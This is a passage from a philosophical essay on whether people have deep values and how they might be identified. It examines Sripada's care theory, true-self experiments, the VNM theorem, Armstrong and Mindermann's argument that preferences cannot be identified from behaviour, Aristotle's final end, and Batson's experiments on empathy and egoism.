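If deep values are cares, then the claim that people have deep values is not entirely separate from the claim that they would protect them, because anyone with a care has, by definition, some wish to keep it. But this is much weaker than the goal preservation Bostrom describes, in which an agent keeps a goal as a means to achieving it. Katya may want to go on caring about the sick whether or not that helps them, and she may give up the care when something else matters more. The definition also excludes final goals that people wouldn't mind losing. Ben wants his hockey team to win for its own sake, but if he wouldn't mind waking up indifferent to hockey, he doesn't care about it in Sripada's sense.

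The best example for Sripada's theory is Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck decides he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When two slave hunters ask about Jim, Huck lies to protect him, though he still believes he is doing wrong. If a person's real values are what he judges best, Huck acted against his real values. Most readers think the lie shows who Huck is, and Sripada can explain this because Huck cares about Jim.

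Addiction is a harder case for Sripada's theory. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that the theory implies people who are struggling to recover are responsible for their relapses. For example, a woman who has organised her days around a drug for ten years may dread losing it, think well of it at times and grieve when she gives it up, yet sincerely want to quit. She seems to have all four dispositions towards the drug. Sripada can say that she cares about recovery as well, but then her deep self contains both sides of the conflict, and the theory doesn't settle which side she should call her own.

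### Where ordinary people look for the true self

Psychologists use the term "true self" for the part of a person that people regard as who he or she really is. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) suspected that people identify it by asking what is good. In their first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better (such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one), for the worse (such as the reverse) or in a neutral way (such as switching from one kind of computer to another). Participants then chose whether each change came from the person's true self, surface self or neither. They credited good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. The moral direction of the change accounted for 39% of the variance in their choices that remained after excluding other sources of variation.

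The second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently. For example, one person went from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and another went from atheism to religion. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. Agreement was higher when the change matched the participant's own politics. The effect was small, explaining 4% of the variance, and its margin of error reached down to zero.

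In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The effect of moral direction was smaller than before, explaining 20% of the variance, but still large for this kind of research. The political effect grew to 35%. The findings therefore seem reliable, though estimates of their size vary widely.

In a third study, Newman and colleagues described a man who was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to place the attraction in his true self, while conservatives tended to place the belief there. Neither group consistently favoured feelings over beliefs, or the reverse. When the man instead approved of same-sex couples but felt repelled by them, many participants put both the approval and the repulsion in his true self.

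The questions can be criticized on two grounds. Newman and colleagues told participants that the surface self meant what a person had learned from society or from others. Someone who chose it for the father who became a deadbeat may have meant only that bad company had led him astray, which is a guess about causes and could be right. The wording about something deep within "calling" a person also suits a vocation better than a vice. It would be odd to say that something deep within a man had always called him to neglect his children, even if he had always been inclined to.

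Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked what a person would have to lose to become someone else. According to a summary of the experiments by Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), adults imagined that another person's traits had changed and judged how much the person would change. They judged that changes in moral traits, such as empathy or criminality, would change the person most, more than changes in traits such as shyness. This goes against a long tradition in philosophy that ties personal identity to memory.

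Strohminger and Nichols then studied families who had watched such changes happen, comparing relatives of patients with three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages moral capacities, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly damages movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to say that the patient had changed "deep down". Across the diseases, how much relatives still saw the patient as the same person depended almost entirely on how much of the patient's moral character remained.

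These relatives had known the patients for years, so their answers can't be a result of reading very short stories about strangers. But the same relatives judged both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, and a wife whose husband has turned cold and cruel may answer both questions out of grief. Her answer may also be about their marriage, since it is easier for her to go on living with a man who forgets her birthday than with one who no longer minds when she cries.

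People tend to see other people's true selves as good, just as they see their own, as Strohminger and colleagues point out, even though they are usually harsher on others than on themselves. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to explain the belief. Pessimists and misanthropes have the same tendency, and researchers have found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. People even judge that rock bands, universities and academic conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse, even though presumably nobody thinks these have a moral core. So the tendency probably comes from a general habit of thinking about what things essentially are, and that habit would lead people to the same conclusion about humans whether or not humans had anything good deep down.

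### What biased answers can show

If people call "deep" whatever they approve of, their judgments are poor evidence about anyone's hidden structure. A liberal's politics partly predict her verdict on the conflicted man before she knows anything else about him. To the extent that she would have called his attraction deep regardless of its place in his life, her verdict is evidence only about her.

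The same problem affects what people say about themselves. In studies reviewed by Strohminger and colleagues, people tend to describe a change for the better as discovering something that was already there. This tendency, as well as the poor memory for old opinions that Bem and McConnell found, could explain why the man who praised the novel said "all along." Surveys that question the same people years apart avoid this problem because they don't rely on people's memory of their past values.

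Strohminger and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They argue that what people place in the true self depends on their own values, and that people go on believing in a good true self when all the evidence is against it. Both are fair criticisms of ordinary belief, but the second needs a small qualification, since people did stop calling someone's true self good when experimenters told them outright that it was bad.

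But people's bias in judging which values are deep does not show that no values are. Football supporters' views on whether a striker was offside can often be predicted from the team they support, but the striker was still either offside or not. Sripada similarly distinguishes the attitudes that a person or an observer takes to be deep from those that have the dispositions that make up caring. People can be wrong about which attitudes are deep without changing which ones have those dispositions.

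The comparison works only if some rule, like the offside rule, determines which values are a person's real ones. Frankfurt, Watson and Sripada each offer one, and none of their rules depends on the observer's approval. It's less clear that people follow any such rule when they ordinarily talk about a true self. A mother who says that her violent son is good deep down may mean that he could be good, or that the good in him is the part worth encouraging, rather than making a claim about his present psychology. If so, no fact about his desires would prove her wrong, and her remark wouldn't be evidence that he has a deep value.

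The experiments also cause trouble for the philosophers, who test their rules against intuitions about cases. Readers think that the unwilling addict's real wish is to abstain and that Huck's lie expresses his real self. But they also think that abstaining is good for the addict and that protecting Jim was right, so their approval may explain both intuitions. Suppose another boy judges he ought to hide Jim but, when the slave hunters arrive, is overcome by loyalty to his town and gives Jim away. If he has cared about the town all his life, Sripada's theory implies that the betrayal expresses his deep self as fully as the lie expresses Huck's. Many people would probably say instead that he betrayed himself. Either the theory is wrong about him or their intuition comes from approving of hiding Jim, and intuition can't settle which.

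That leaves the dispositions, which someone could look for without first deciding whether they are admirable. To learn whether the man who praised the novel cares about honesty, it would help to know whether the lie bothered him that night, and whether he tells the truth the next time he has something to lose by it. His friends' opinions about who he really is would add little, especially if his friends all value honesty.

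## Can deep values be worked out from behaviour?

What the man who praised the novel does, such as whether he tells the truth next time, seems a safer guide to his values than his own account or his friends' opinions. Economists use the same idea when they infer people's "revealed preferences" from their choices. If someone's choices are consistent enough, a mathematical method can turn them into a scale of value.

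### How consistent choices yield a utility function

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The preferences are between gambles, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one result. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality, lists four conditions:

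- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

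Suppose Janet prefers a mango to a pear, and a pear to nothing. We can give a mango a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. An experimenter offers her either a pear or a gamble with some chance of a mango and otherwise nothing. She takes the pear when the chance of a mango is 60%, and the gamble when it is 80%. At 70% she doesn't mind which she gets, so the pear has a utility of 0.7.

That number predicts choices she has not yet made, such as one between a 50% chance of a mango and an 80% chance of a pear:

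EU(50% chance of a mango) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

EU(80% chance of a pear) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If Janet meets the four conditions, she will choose the 80% chance of a pear over the 50% chance of a mango. To her, a pear is as good as a 70% chance of a mango. By independence, an 80% chance of a pear is then as good as an 80% chance of getting a 70% chance of a mango. That works out to a 56% chance of a mango, which is better than a 50% chance.

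The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of Janet's choices. But their relative spacing matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry but carrying an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. So knowing that a man ranks kindness above honesty isn't enough to predict what he will do when he is unsure whether the truth would hurt.

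A trader could profit from people who reversed their preferences between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. Philosophers and economists often defend transitivity with a similar case, the money-pump argument. Suppose a man prefers a mango to a pear, a pear to a fig, and a fig to a mango. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the mango's number would have to be higher than itself. He starts with a mango. A trader offers him a fig for the mango and 10 cents, then a pear for the fig and 10 cents, then a mango for the pear and 10 cents. He likes every trade, but he ends up with his mango back and 30 cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

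A man who looks ahead can escape this version. If he knows that there will be only three offers and that trading stops once he refuses one, he can see that accepting the pear will lead him to accept the mango. He prefers a fig to a mango, so he keeps the fig, having paid only 10 cents for a fruit he wanted more than his original one. Philosophers have designed other sequences of offers to exploit people who look ahead, but these depend on further assumptions about how such people reason. In any case, the argument gives people a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but it isn't evidence that they lack them.

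It can also be hard to tell whether someone's preferences are cyclic. The man with the fruit may like variety, so that a fig after a mango is a different outcome for him from a fig after a pear. If so, his preferences are not cyclic, and a utility function can represent everything he did. An observer who divides outcomes finely enough can make any behaviour look consistent. The observer must therefore decide which differences between outcomes could matter to the man before using his choices to infer what he wants.

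Even when the conditions hold, the theorem does not show that the agent has a utility function inside it. Suppose a machine picks fruit by looking up each pair of options in a long printed table. If the entries meet the theorem's conditions, a utility function describes its choices perfectly, but the machine contains only the table. *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia article, makes the same point about people, who can act as if they maximised expected utility without having the concept. The point also applies to the utility functions that researchers have fitted to the answers of AI language models.

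### Many sets of values fit the same behaviour

People often fail to get what they want, and an observer has to allow for this. Computer scientists call the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. A common method assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip at random. In the standard formula, the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference in their value V:

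P(praise) / P(truth) = e^(V(praise) − V(truth))

Suppose a man praises his friends' bad novels nine times out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the method assigns praising them a value 2.2 units higher than telling the truth. But if he loses his nerve whenever a friend is looking at him, his lapses aren't random. The method will count them as evidence of what he wants, and more observations of the same kind will make the wrong estimate look more certain.

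An observer could correct for lost nerve if they knew about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing in advance how the person falls short of rationality. They split an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. A planner p is the agent's way of turning those values into behaviour, including all its biases and weaknesses. Together they produce a policy π, which is a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation:

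p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. This is like trying to find two numbers given only their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

The man with the novelist friend has two options, to praise the book or to tell the truth. At least four combinations of values and planner lead him to praise it:

| Value of praising | Value of telling the truth | How he chooses | What he does |
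|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Praises the book |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value | Praises the book |
| 0 | 0 | Praises bad novels whatever the values are | Praises the book |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the higher value, unless a friend is watching him | Praises the book |

The man in the top row pursues kindness perfectly. In the second row, his values are reversed and he acts against them perfectly. The man in the third row cares about nothing and acts from habit, and the man in the last row values honesty but loses his nerve.

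Watching him in another situation doesn't settle what he values. Suppose he tells a stranger, by letter, that her novel is bad. This fits the man who loses his nerve, but it also fits a man who values kindness to friends and candour to strangers, and chooses perfectly. It fits a man who holds the opposite values and always acts against them too, and a man with a slightly more complicated habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Since the policy π already covers every possible situation, further observation cannot help.

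This matters to anyone who wants to help the man get what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It implies that for any plan a helper follows, there is a reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst that any plan could achieve under any reward function. The man's behaviour alone does not rule out that reward function.

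The perfect opponent is perhaps the least worrying of the rivals. Natural selection could not have eliminated such creatures, because they behave exactly like creatures that pursue the opposite values. But someone who reliably avoids honesty in every situation, and is never disappointed to have avoided it, doesn't want to be honest in any ordinary sense, so the second row looks like the first with the signs changed. This argument doesn't rule out the last row, because a man who loses his nerve in front of friends may pursue honesty everywhere else, and cases like his are the ones people actually argue about.

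### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that preferring simpler theories in this sense favours the wrong pairs.

Suppose the shortest program for a man's whole policy is 1,000 bits long. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits him must be at least about that long, because applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a pair like the one in the top row, by giving a value of 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else, for a total of, say, 1,020 bits. This pair describes a man who never makes a mistake, because he wants to do everything he does, including forgetting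 his keys.

A sensible pair, one that matches how people ordinarily judge his values and his mistakes, probably needs more, because it has to specify the size of each of his biases. For example, it must say how far an arbitrary number shifts what he would pay for wine, and how much more it shifts what he would pay for chocolate. Suppose this takes 1,300 bits. If each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, the sensible pair starts out 2²⁸⁰ times less probable than the pair on which he never errs. Observing him cannot change that ratio, because both pairs predict his behaviour perfectly. The reverse of the sensible pair would also be nearly as short, because it adds only two minus signs.

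The claim that sensible pairs are longer is the weakest step. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture because nobody has an exact definition of a sensible pair. Their main evidence is that judgments of rationality depend on details that the behaviour doesn't contain. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

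But if a man's brain really does rank outcomes and then pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for his behaviour might work in the same way. The sensible pair would then be about as short as any other, so simplicity would no longer count against it but still wouldn't single it out. How short a program is also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but they would first have to know which pair was sensible.

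If an agent's behaviour isn't enough to work out its values, an observer might look at its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting as if he had a very strong hand. Alice stays in, or "calls", rather than folding. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, even though her values in one are the opposite of her values in the other.

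If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. A money-seeking Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while a love-struck Alice estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. The code distinguishes them only if the part labelled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would have to work out what each part represents. Even so, the observer could learn more this way than by watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof therefore shows only that a complete record of behaviour would not identify people's values, not that people lack definite values.

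### Is there a line between a preference and a bias?

On LessWrong in 2010, Phil Goetz went further and denied that brains have separate parts for values and for ways of pursuing them. One of his examples is a moth that steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle, although he notes that biologists dispute whether moths do this. Near a lamp, the same wiring makes the moth fly in circles. Someone could describe the moth as wanting to keep a light at a fixed angle, as believing that the lamp is the moon, or as acting on reflex, without wants or beliefs. Goetz thinks that nothing in the moth's brain makes one description more accurate than the others.

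Goetz also tells a story, which he describes as allegedly true, about a psychology professor who paced back and forth while lecturing on conditioning. His students decided to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner. When they asked him why, he was surprised, because he had not noticed. Goetz says there is no right answer as to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that turned into a bias when the next semester began and he still stood in the corner.

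The same problem arises whenever someone systematically departs from the values an observer has listed for them. The observer can say either that the person is biased or that the list is incomplete. Goetz considers separating biases from values by what evolution selected a behaviour for, or by what the creature itself pursues, and finds that people's intuitions follow neither rule consistently.

Goetz concludes that values form a network without foundations, in which each value depends on others and on the environment. He compares this to geometry, where mathematicians can choose different statements as axioms and derive the rest. A network of human values can settle into several stable arrangements, such as a devout Catholic's or a modern liberal's, and the verdicts of each seem obvious to the person who has it. Goetz doesn't think observing more behaviour would help, because finding someone's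 "true" values would require knowing what they would value if they thought differently or lived in a different environment, and their present behaviour doesn't contain that information. He thinks human values can be reproduced exactly only by producing more humans.

The story of the professor doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a further experiment could tell the possibilities apart. Next year's students could look interested when he moves to the right. If he drifts to the right within a few weeks, he is still responding to their attention. If he stays on the left in front of a bored class, he has a habit that no longer depends on their attention. Someone could also tell him what the students did. He might laugh and start pacing again, or say that he likes having people listen and will stay where he is. Unlike moths, people can often learn why they behave as they do and then decide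 whether to continue, which gives the distinction between a preference and a bias some meaning.

The comparison with geometry also has limits. When two sets of axioms yield the same theorems, the choice between them is only a matter of convenience. But often one want depends on another and not the other way round. The brother wants to give his sister penicillin because he wants her to live. To say that he wants her alive so that he can give her penicillin would be mistaken, not just inconvenient. Goetz may be right that many values support one another without any of them being basic. An observer can test whether that is true of a particular pair of values by removing one of them.

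His point about new environments is stronger. Suppose a man has always been able to be both honest and kind to his friends. Nothing he has done shows which he would keep if he had to give one up. If Nozick was right about how people decide, there may be no fact about which matters more to him until he makes that choice.

### What counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as an error. An observer might assume that a choice is a mistake if the person made it while a friend was watching and later regretted it. If the man lay awake after praising the novel, this assumption implies that he valued honesty more and lost his nerve. Another observer might assume that regret is only tiredness, and conclude that he got what he wanted. Asking him doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour,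 and treating it as sincere and well informed is a further assumption.

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. They can't have derived these judgments from behaviour alone either, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would let an observer work out someone's values well enough to help them. The answer would still depend on the observer's assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that claims about what ought to be never follow from claims about what is.

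The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that one such assumption is unavoidable. A linguist studying an unknown language with no dictionary can't work out what the speakers mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. Davidson argued that she has to start by supposing that most of their beliefs are true and that their thoughts are mostly consistent. He called this the principle of charity. If she supposed instead that the speakers were wrong about almost everything, she would have no reason to think that they had beliefs at all.

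The principle of charity rules out interpreting a man as always acting against what he wants, or as acting from habit and wanting nothing. It is less useful for choosing between readings that both make him mostly sensible. He could be a kind man who puts his friend's feelings first or an honest man who lost his nerve once, and both are easy to understand. These two readings lead to different expectations about what he will do when no one is watching him. They therefore differ from the equally good interpretations that Davidson accepted a person could have, which he compared to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, because those scales record the same temperatures in different numbers.

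The philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of whether someone has a belief or desire. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a human body from physics. They would be amazed by a woman who, after a short telephone call, could predict that her husband would arrive within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. She can do this with almost no knowledge of the particles involved because she knows what he wants and believes. Dennett thought that such patterns of belief and desire are real because someone who ignored them would miss a way of predicting behaviour from very little information.

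This is a good reply to part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They assume the observer knows the complete policy, so every pair that fits it predicts equally well. Real observers have seen only a small part of what a person would do. The theory that a man wants to do whatever he does is useless to them because it doesn't predict anything he hasn't already done. The theory that he hates hurting his friends predicts much more. But a successful prediction supports only the pattern in his behaviour, not a particular motive for it. The wife's prediction would be just as successful if her husband brought the wine out of habit or fear of his boss.

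The man with the novelist friend could face such a test if she sent him her next manuscript by post. If he values honesty and only loses his nerve in company, he should write back that it is bad, but if he puts her feelings first, he should praise it again. One letter wouldn't prove much, but a few years of letters and dinners might clearly favour one reading, or might leave both with about the same number of failed predictions. Dennett accepted that such a tie could happen, and that no deeper fact would then decide between the readings. Someone who thinks deep values are hidden causes would say that the answer is in the man's brain even if his behaviour never reveals it.

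## Do human beings have a top-level goal?

Katya's reasons for catching a bus end with helping people in need, and Ben's reasons for watching hockey end with his team's winning. Each also wants other things, and their reasons for wanting those may end somewhere else. If so, neither has a top-level goal. Many philosophers have thought that people do have one, and the best-known argument comes at the start of Aristotle's main work on ethics.

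### Does every chain of wants end in the same place?

People make bridles for the sake of riding, and soldiers ride for the sake of victory. Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". He concludes that people must want something for its own sake. He calls this the chief good, which assumes there is only one.

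Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- Every chain of wants ends in something.
- There is something in which every chain of wants ends.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The woman who wants both a healthy daughter and a just country has chains that end in two places. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, which defends Aristotle, mentions a common comparison with roads, which all end somewhere but not all in the same place. Logicians call this mistaken inference a quantifier shift, because it changes the order of "every" and "some". The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach were among those who accused Aristotle of it, as Green (2015) explains in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*.

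Aristotle may not have made this mistake, since his sentence begins with "if". In *Aristotle on the Best Good*, Vranas (2005) reads the sentence as combining two assumptions. The first is that there is a universal end, meaning one for whose sake people pursue everything else. The second is that there is at least one end they don't pursue for the sake of anything else. Suppose happiness is a universal end. Then people pursue health, money and everything else for its sake, so only happiness could be an end they don't pursue for the sake of something else. By the second assumption, such an end exists, so it must be happiness. There can't be a second universal end, because people would then pursue happiness for the sake of that one.

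This argument is valid, but it assumes that a universal end exists, which is the disputed point. Aristotle supports the assumption by saying that politics directs the other crafts, so its end includes theirs. That may describe a well-run city, but it is weak evidence of what each citizen wants. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* instead reads him as advising people to organise their lives around one final end. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that not doing so is a sign of great folly. If he is right that some people are guilty of this folly, not everyone already has such an end.

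The regress argument has a second gap. A man might run to stay fit, stay fit to sleep well, and sleep well so that he can run. His reasons form a loop, so they neither go on to infinity nor end anywhere. Someone could object that if he wants none of these things for its own sake, he never gets anything he really wants. Vranas answers that the man may also want one of them, such as running, for its own sake, which would make it a final goal even though he also pursues it as a means.

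A circle of this kind still needs a beginning. People get new wants by working out how to satisfy the wants they already have, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that not all wants can come about this way. A baby's hunger, for instance, doesn't. The want that started the circle may have since disappeared, though. For example, the man may have taken up running to impress someone he no longer remembers.

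### Happiness as one end or as many

Aristotle calls the chief good *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", though it means living well more than feeling cheerful. He says people would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even if they led to nothing else, but they also choose these for the sake of happiness, and nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else.

Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that Aristotle confused two ideas of happiness. A dominant end is a single object, such as money, fame or science, to which a person subordinates everything else. An inclusive end is a plan for getting as many as possible of the things a person wants, with priorities among them. Hardie thinks Aristotle's official view makes philosophy the dominant end, but that some of Aristotle's remarks fit an inclusive end better. For example, Aristotle says happiness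 can't be one good among others, because then adding even the smallest other good would make it more desirable.

Very few people live for a dominant end. Hardie suggests the political ambition of the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli and Henry James's devotion to the novel as examples, but he adds that even a genius can have a wide variety of interests. He also thinks it would be a mistake to live this way, because no single object, not even philosophy, is worth giving up all the others.

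The inclusive reading is more plausible. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, explains how someone can want a thing both for its own sake and for the sake of happiness. Putting is for the sake of playing golf, but it is part of the game rather than a means to it. Friendship could be part of a happy life in the same way, and still be something people want for itself.

If being part of a goal counts as serving it, then an inclusive happiness could be a top-level goal, but it would explain much less than a dominant one. Knowing that Disraeli lives for power lets us predict much of what he will do. If we know only that a woman wants a life containing everything she cares about, we still have to ask what she cares about. Her daughter's health is in her plan because she already wanted it. She would probably also want her daughter to be healthy after her own death, when it could no longer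 add to her life in any ordinary sense.

Not everyone has such a plan, either. Hardie quotes the 17th-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who denied that there is any "utmost aim" and called happiness a continual progress of desire from one object to another. Hardie replies that people can plan even that kind of progress, and that anyone who holds back from one thing for fear of losing another is planning a little. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the things people protect this way have anything in common.

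### Is the goal always one's own benefit?

The most popular candidate for a top-level goal is the agent's own benefit. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) describes psychological egoism as the view that all of a person's intentional actions are ultimately self-interested. Hedonism, its best-known version, is the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. According to a story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, when someone asked Hobbes why he had given money to a beggar, he replied that it relieved his own distress at seeing the beggar's distress.

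In 1726 Joseph Butler, an English bishop, famously objected to hedonism on the grounds that pleasure depends on wanting things other than pleasure. He thought people enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because they have an appetite only for food. Ben enjoys a victory because he wants his team to win, while a passer-by who doesn't care gets no pleasure from it. Butler would say that if Ben wanted only pleasure, he would have no reason to enjoy the win, and so no pleasure to pursue.

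The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that this objection doesn't refute hedonism. Even if Ben's pleasure depends on his wanting to win, he may want to win only because he expects to enjoy it. People enjoy getting money, though most want it as a means. And some pleasures, such as the smell of lilac, don't depend on any earlier want. But Butler does show that Ben's pleasure is poor evidence for hedonism, because he would be just as pleased if he had wanted the win for its own sake.

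Butler also gave the example of revenge. The encyclopedia's article on altruism notes that a wish to see an enemy harmed aims at neither one's own benefit nor the enemy's. Other examples are wanting great works of art to survive and wanting to do one's duty. If people want any of these things as ends in themselves, egoism is false, even if nobody is ever altruistic. A hedonist can reply that the avenger wants the satisfaction of revenge, and the example alone can't show whether this is true.

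### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson looked for situations in which people who wanted to help someone else would behave differently from people who wanted to feel better themselves. He hypothesized that empathic concern makes people want to help another person for that person's sake. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes empathic concern as an emotion, such as sympathy, directed at someone in need.

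In 1981, Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on a recording. After two of ten planned rounds, she said that a childhood accident had made her react strongly to shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining rounds.

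The researchers varied how easily participants could avoid watching and how similar Elaine seemed to them. Some participants had agreed to watch only the first two rounds, so they would not have to see any more if they refused to help. The others would have to watch all ten. The researchers also gave each participant a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either like or unlike the participant's own. They did this because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them.

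If empathic people help in order to stop their own unpleasant feelings, they should help less when they can stop watching. If they help for Elaine's sake, an easy escape should make little difference, because leaving does nothing for her. With 11 women in each group, the proportions who offered to take the shocks were:

| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
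| Elaine like the participant (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the women who had been led to feel less empathy left when they could, as egoism predicts. Most of the women in the bottom row helped whether or not they could leave. The difference between 91% and 82% is one person, so it isn't meaningful, but the drop from 64% to 18% is large even for such small groups. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article for general readers, researchers have run more than half a dozen experiments based on the same logic and found consistent results.

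One egoist reply is that leaving the room may not end the feeling. If a woman who identifies with Elaine expects to keep thinking about her all evening, helping is her only real escape. *Premature Release of the Prime* describes two experiments by Eric Stocks that tested this reply. Stocks told some people that a training technique would soon erase their memory of the person in need, and told others that it would strengthen the memory. Egoists would predict less helping from people who expected to forget, but among those who felt strong empathy, they were about as willing to help as people who expected to remember.

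Another reply is that people have learned to expect criticism if they refuse to help someone they feel sorry for. In 1986, Fultz and colleagues, who included Batson, let some people decide anonymously whether to help and still found that empathy increased helping. But their two experiments had only 22 and 32 participants, and when McCauley and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 with 280 students, they did not get the original result. A review of many studies also found that asking people to imagine how someone feels, a common way of producing empathy, doesn't reliably increase it compared with giving them no instructions. This criticism doesn't directly affect the experiment with Elaine, which relied on similarity instead.

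Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) tested the same reply with 100 Japanese students. Each student divided 500 yen between themselves and a stranger who, in some cases, had just lost 400 yen in a lottery. When the stranger would learn the amount and the giver's room number, students gave an average of 318 yen after a loss and 192 yen otherwise. When the stranger would not know that anyone had made such a decision, the averages barely differed, at 210 yen after a loss and 229 yen otherwise. Yamamoto and Hashimoto conclude that people help the unlucky because they care how others judge them.

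But their experiment is a weak test of Batson's hypothesis, because students who heard about the loss did not report more empathy than the others. Yamamoto and Hashimoto suggest that the questionnaire may not have detected it, or that losing 400 yen is not sad enough to produce much. Students may also have been trying to be fair, since each had a separate 500 yen for taking part and the unlucky stranger had only 100 left. In that case the results show that people are fairer when someone can see them, but not why they help a person they feel sorry for.

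A third egoist reply is that people help to feel good about having helped. In a 1988 experiment, Batson and colleagues found that people who felt empathy were just as pleased when someone else's shocks stopped without their help as when they had stopped the shocks themselves. This counts against the idea that they wanted credit for helping, but they could still have wanted the pleasure of knowing that the other person was safe.

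Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person, so they are in a sense helping themselves when they help. When they took this feeling of oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted how much help people said they would give. But their participants only imagined helping, and Batson's group found in its own experiments that the effect of empathy remained. The proposal also doesn't easily explain why a woman would take Elaine's shocks, since if she literally thought she and Elaine were one, she would gain nothing by moving the shocks from one of them to the other.

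Egoists can always suggest another hidden pleasure as a motive. A mother who could either save her child or take a pill that made her believe, falsely, that the child was safe would surely save the child. A hedonist can answer that she does so to avoid the horror she feels at the thought of taking the pill. But the thought horrifies her because she wants the child to be safe. The hedonist then has to show that she wants this only as a means to her own comfort, even though the pill would give her comfort more reliably.

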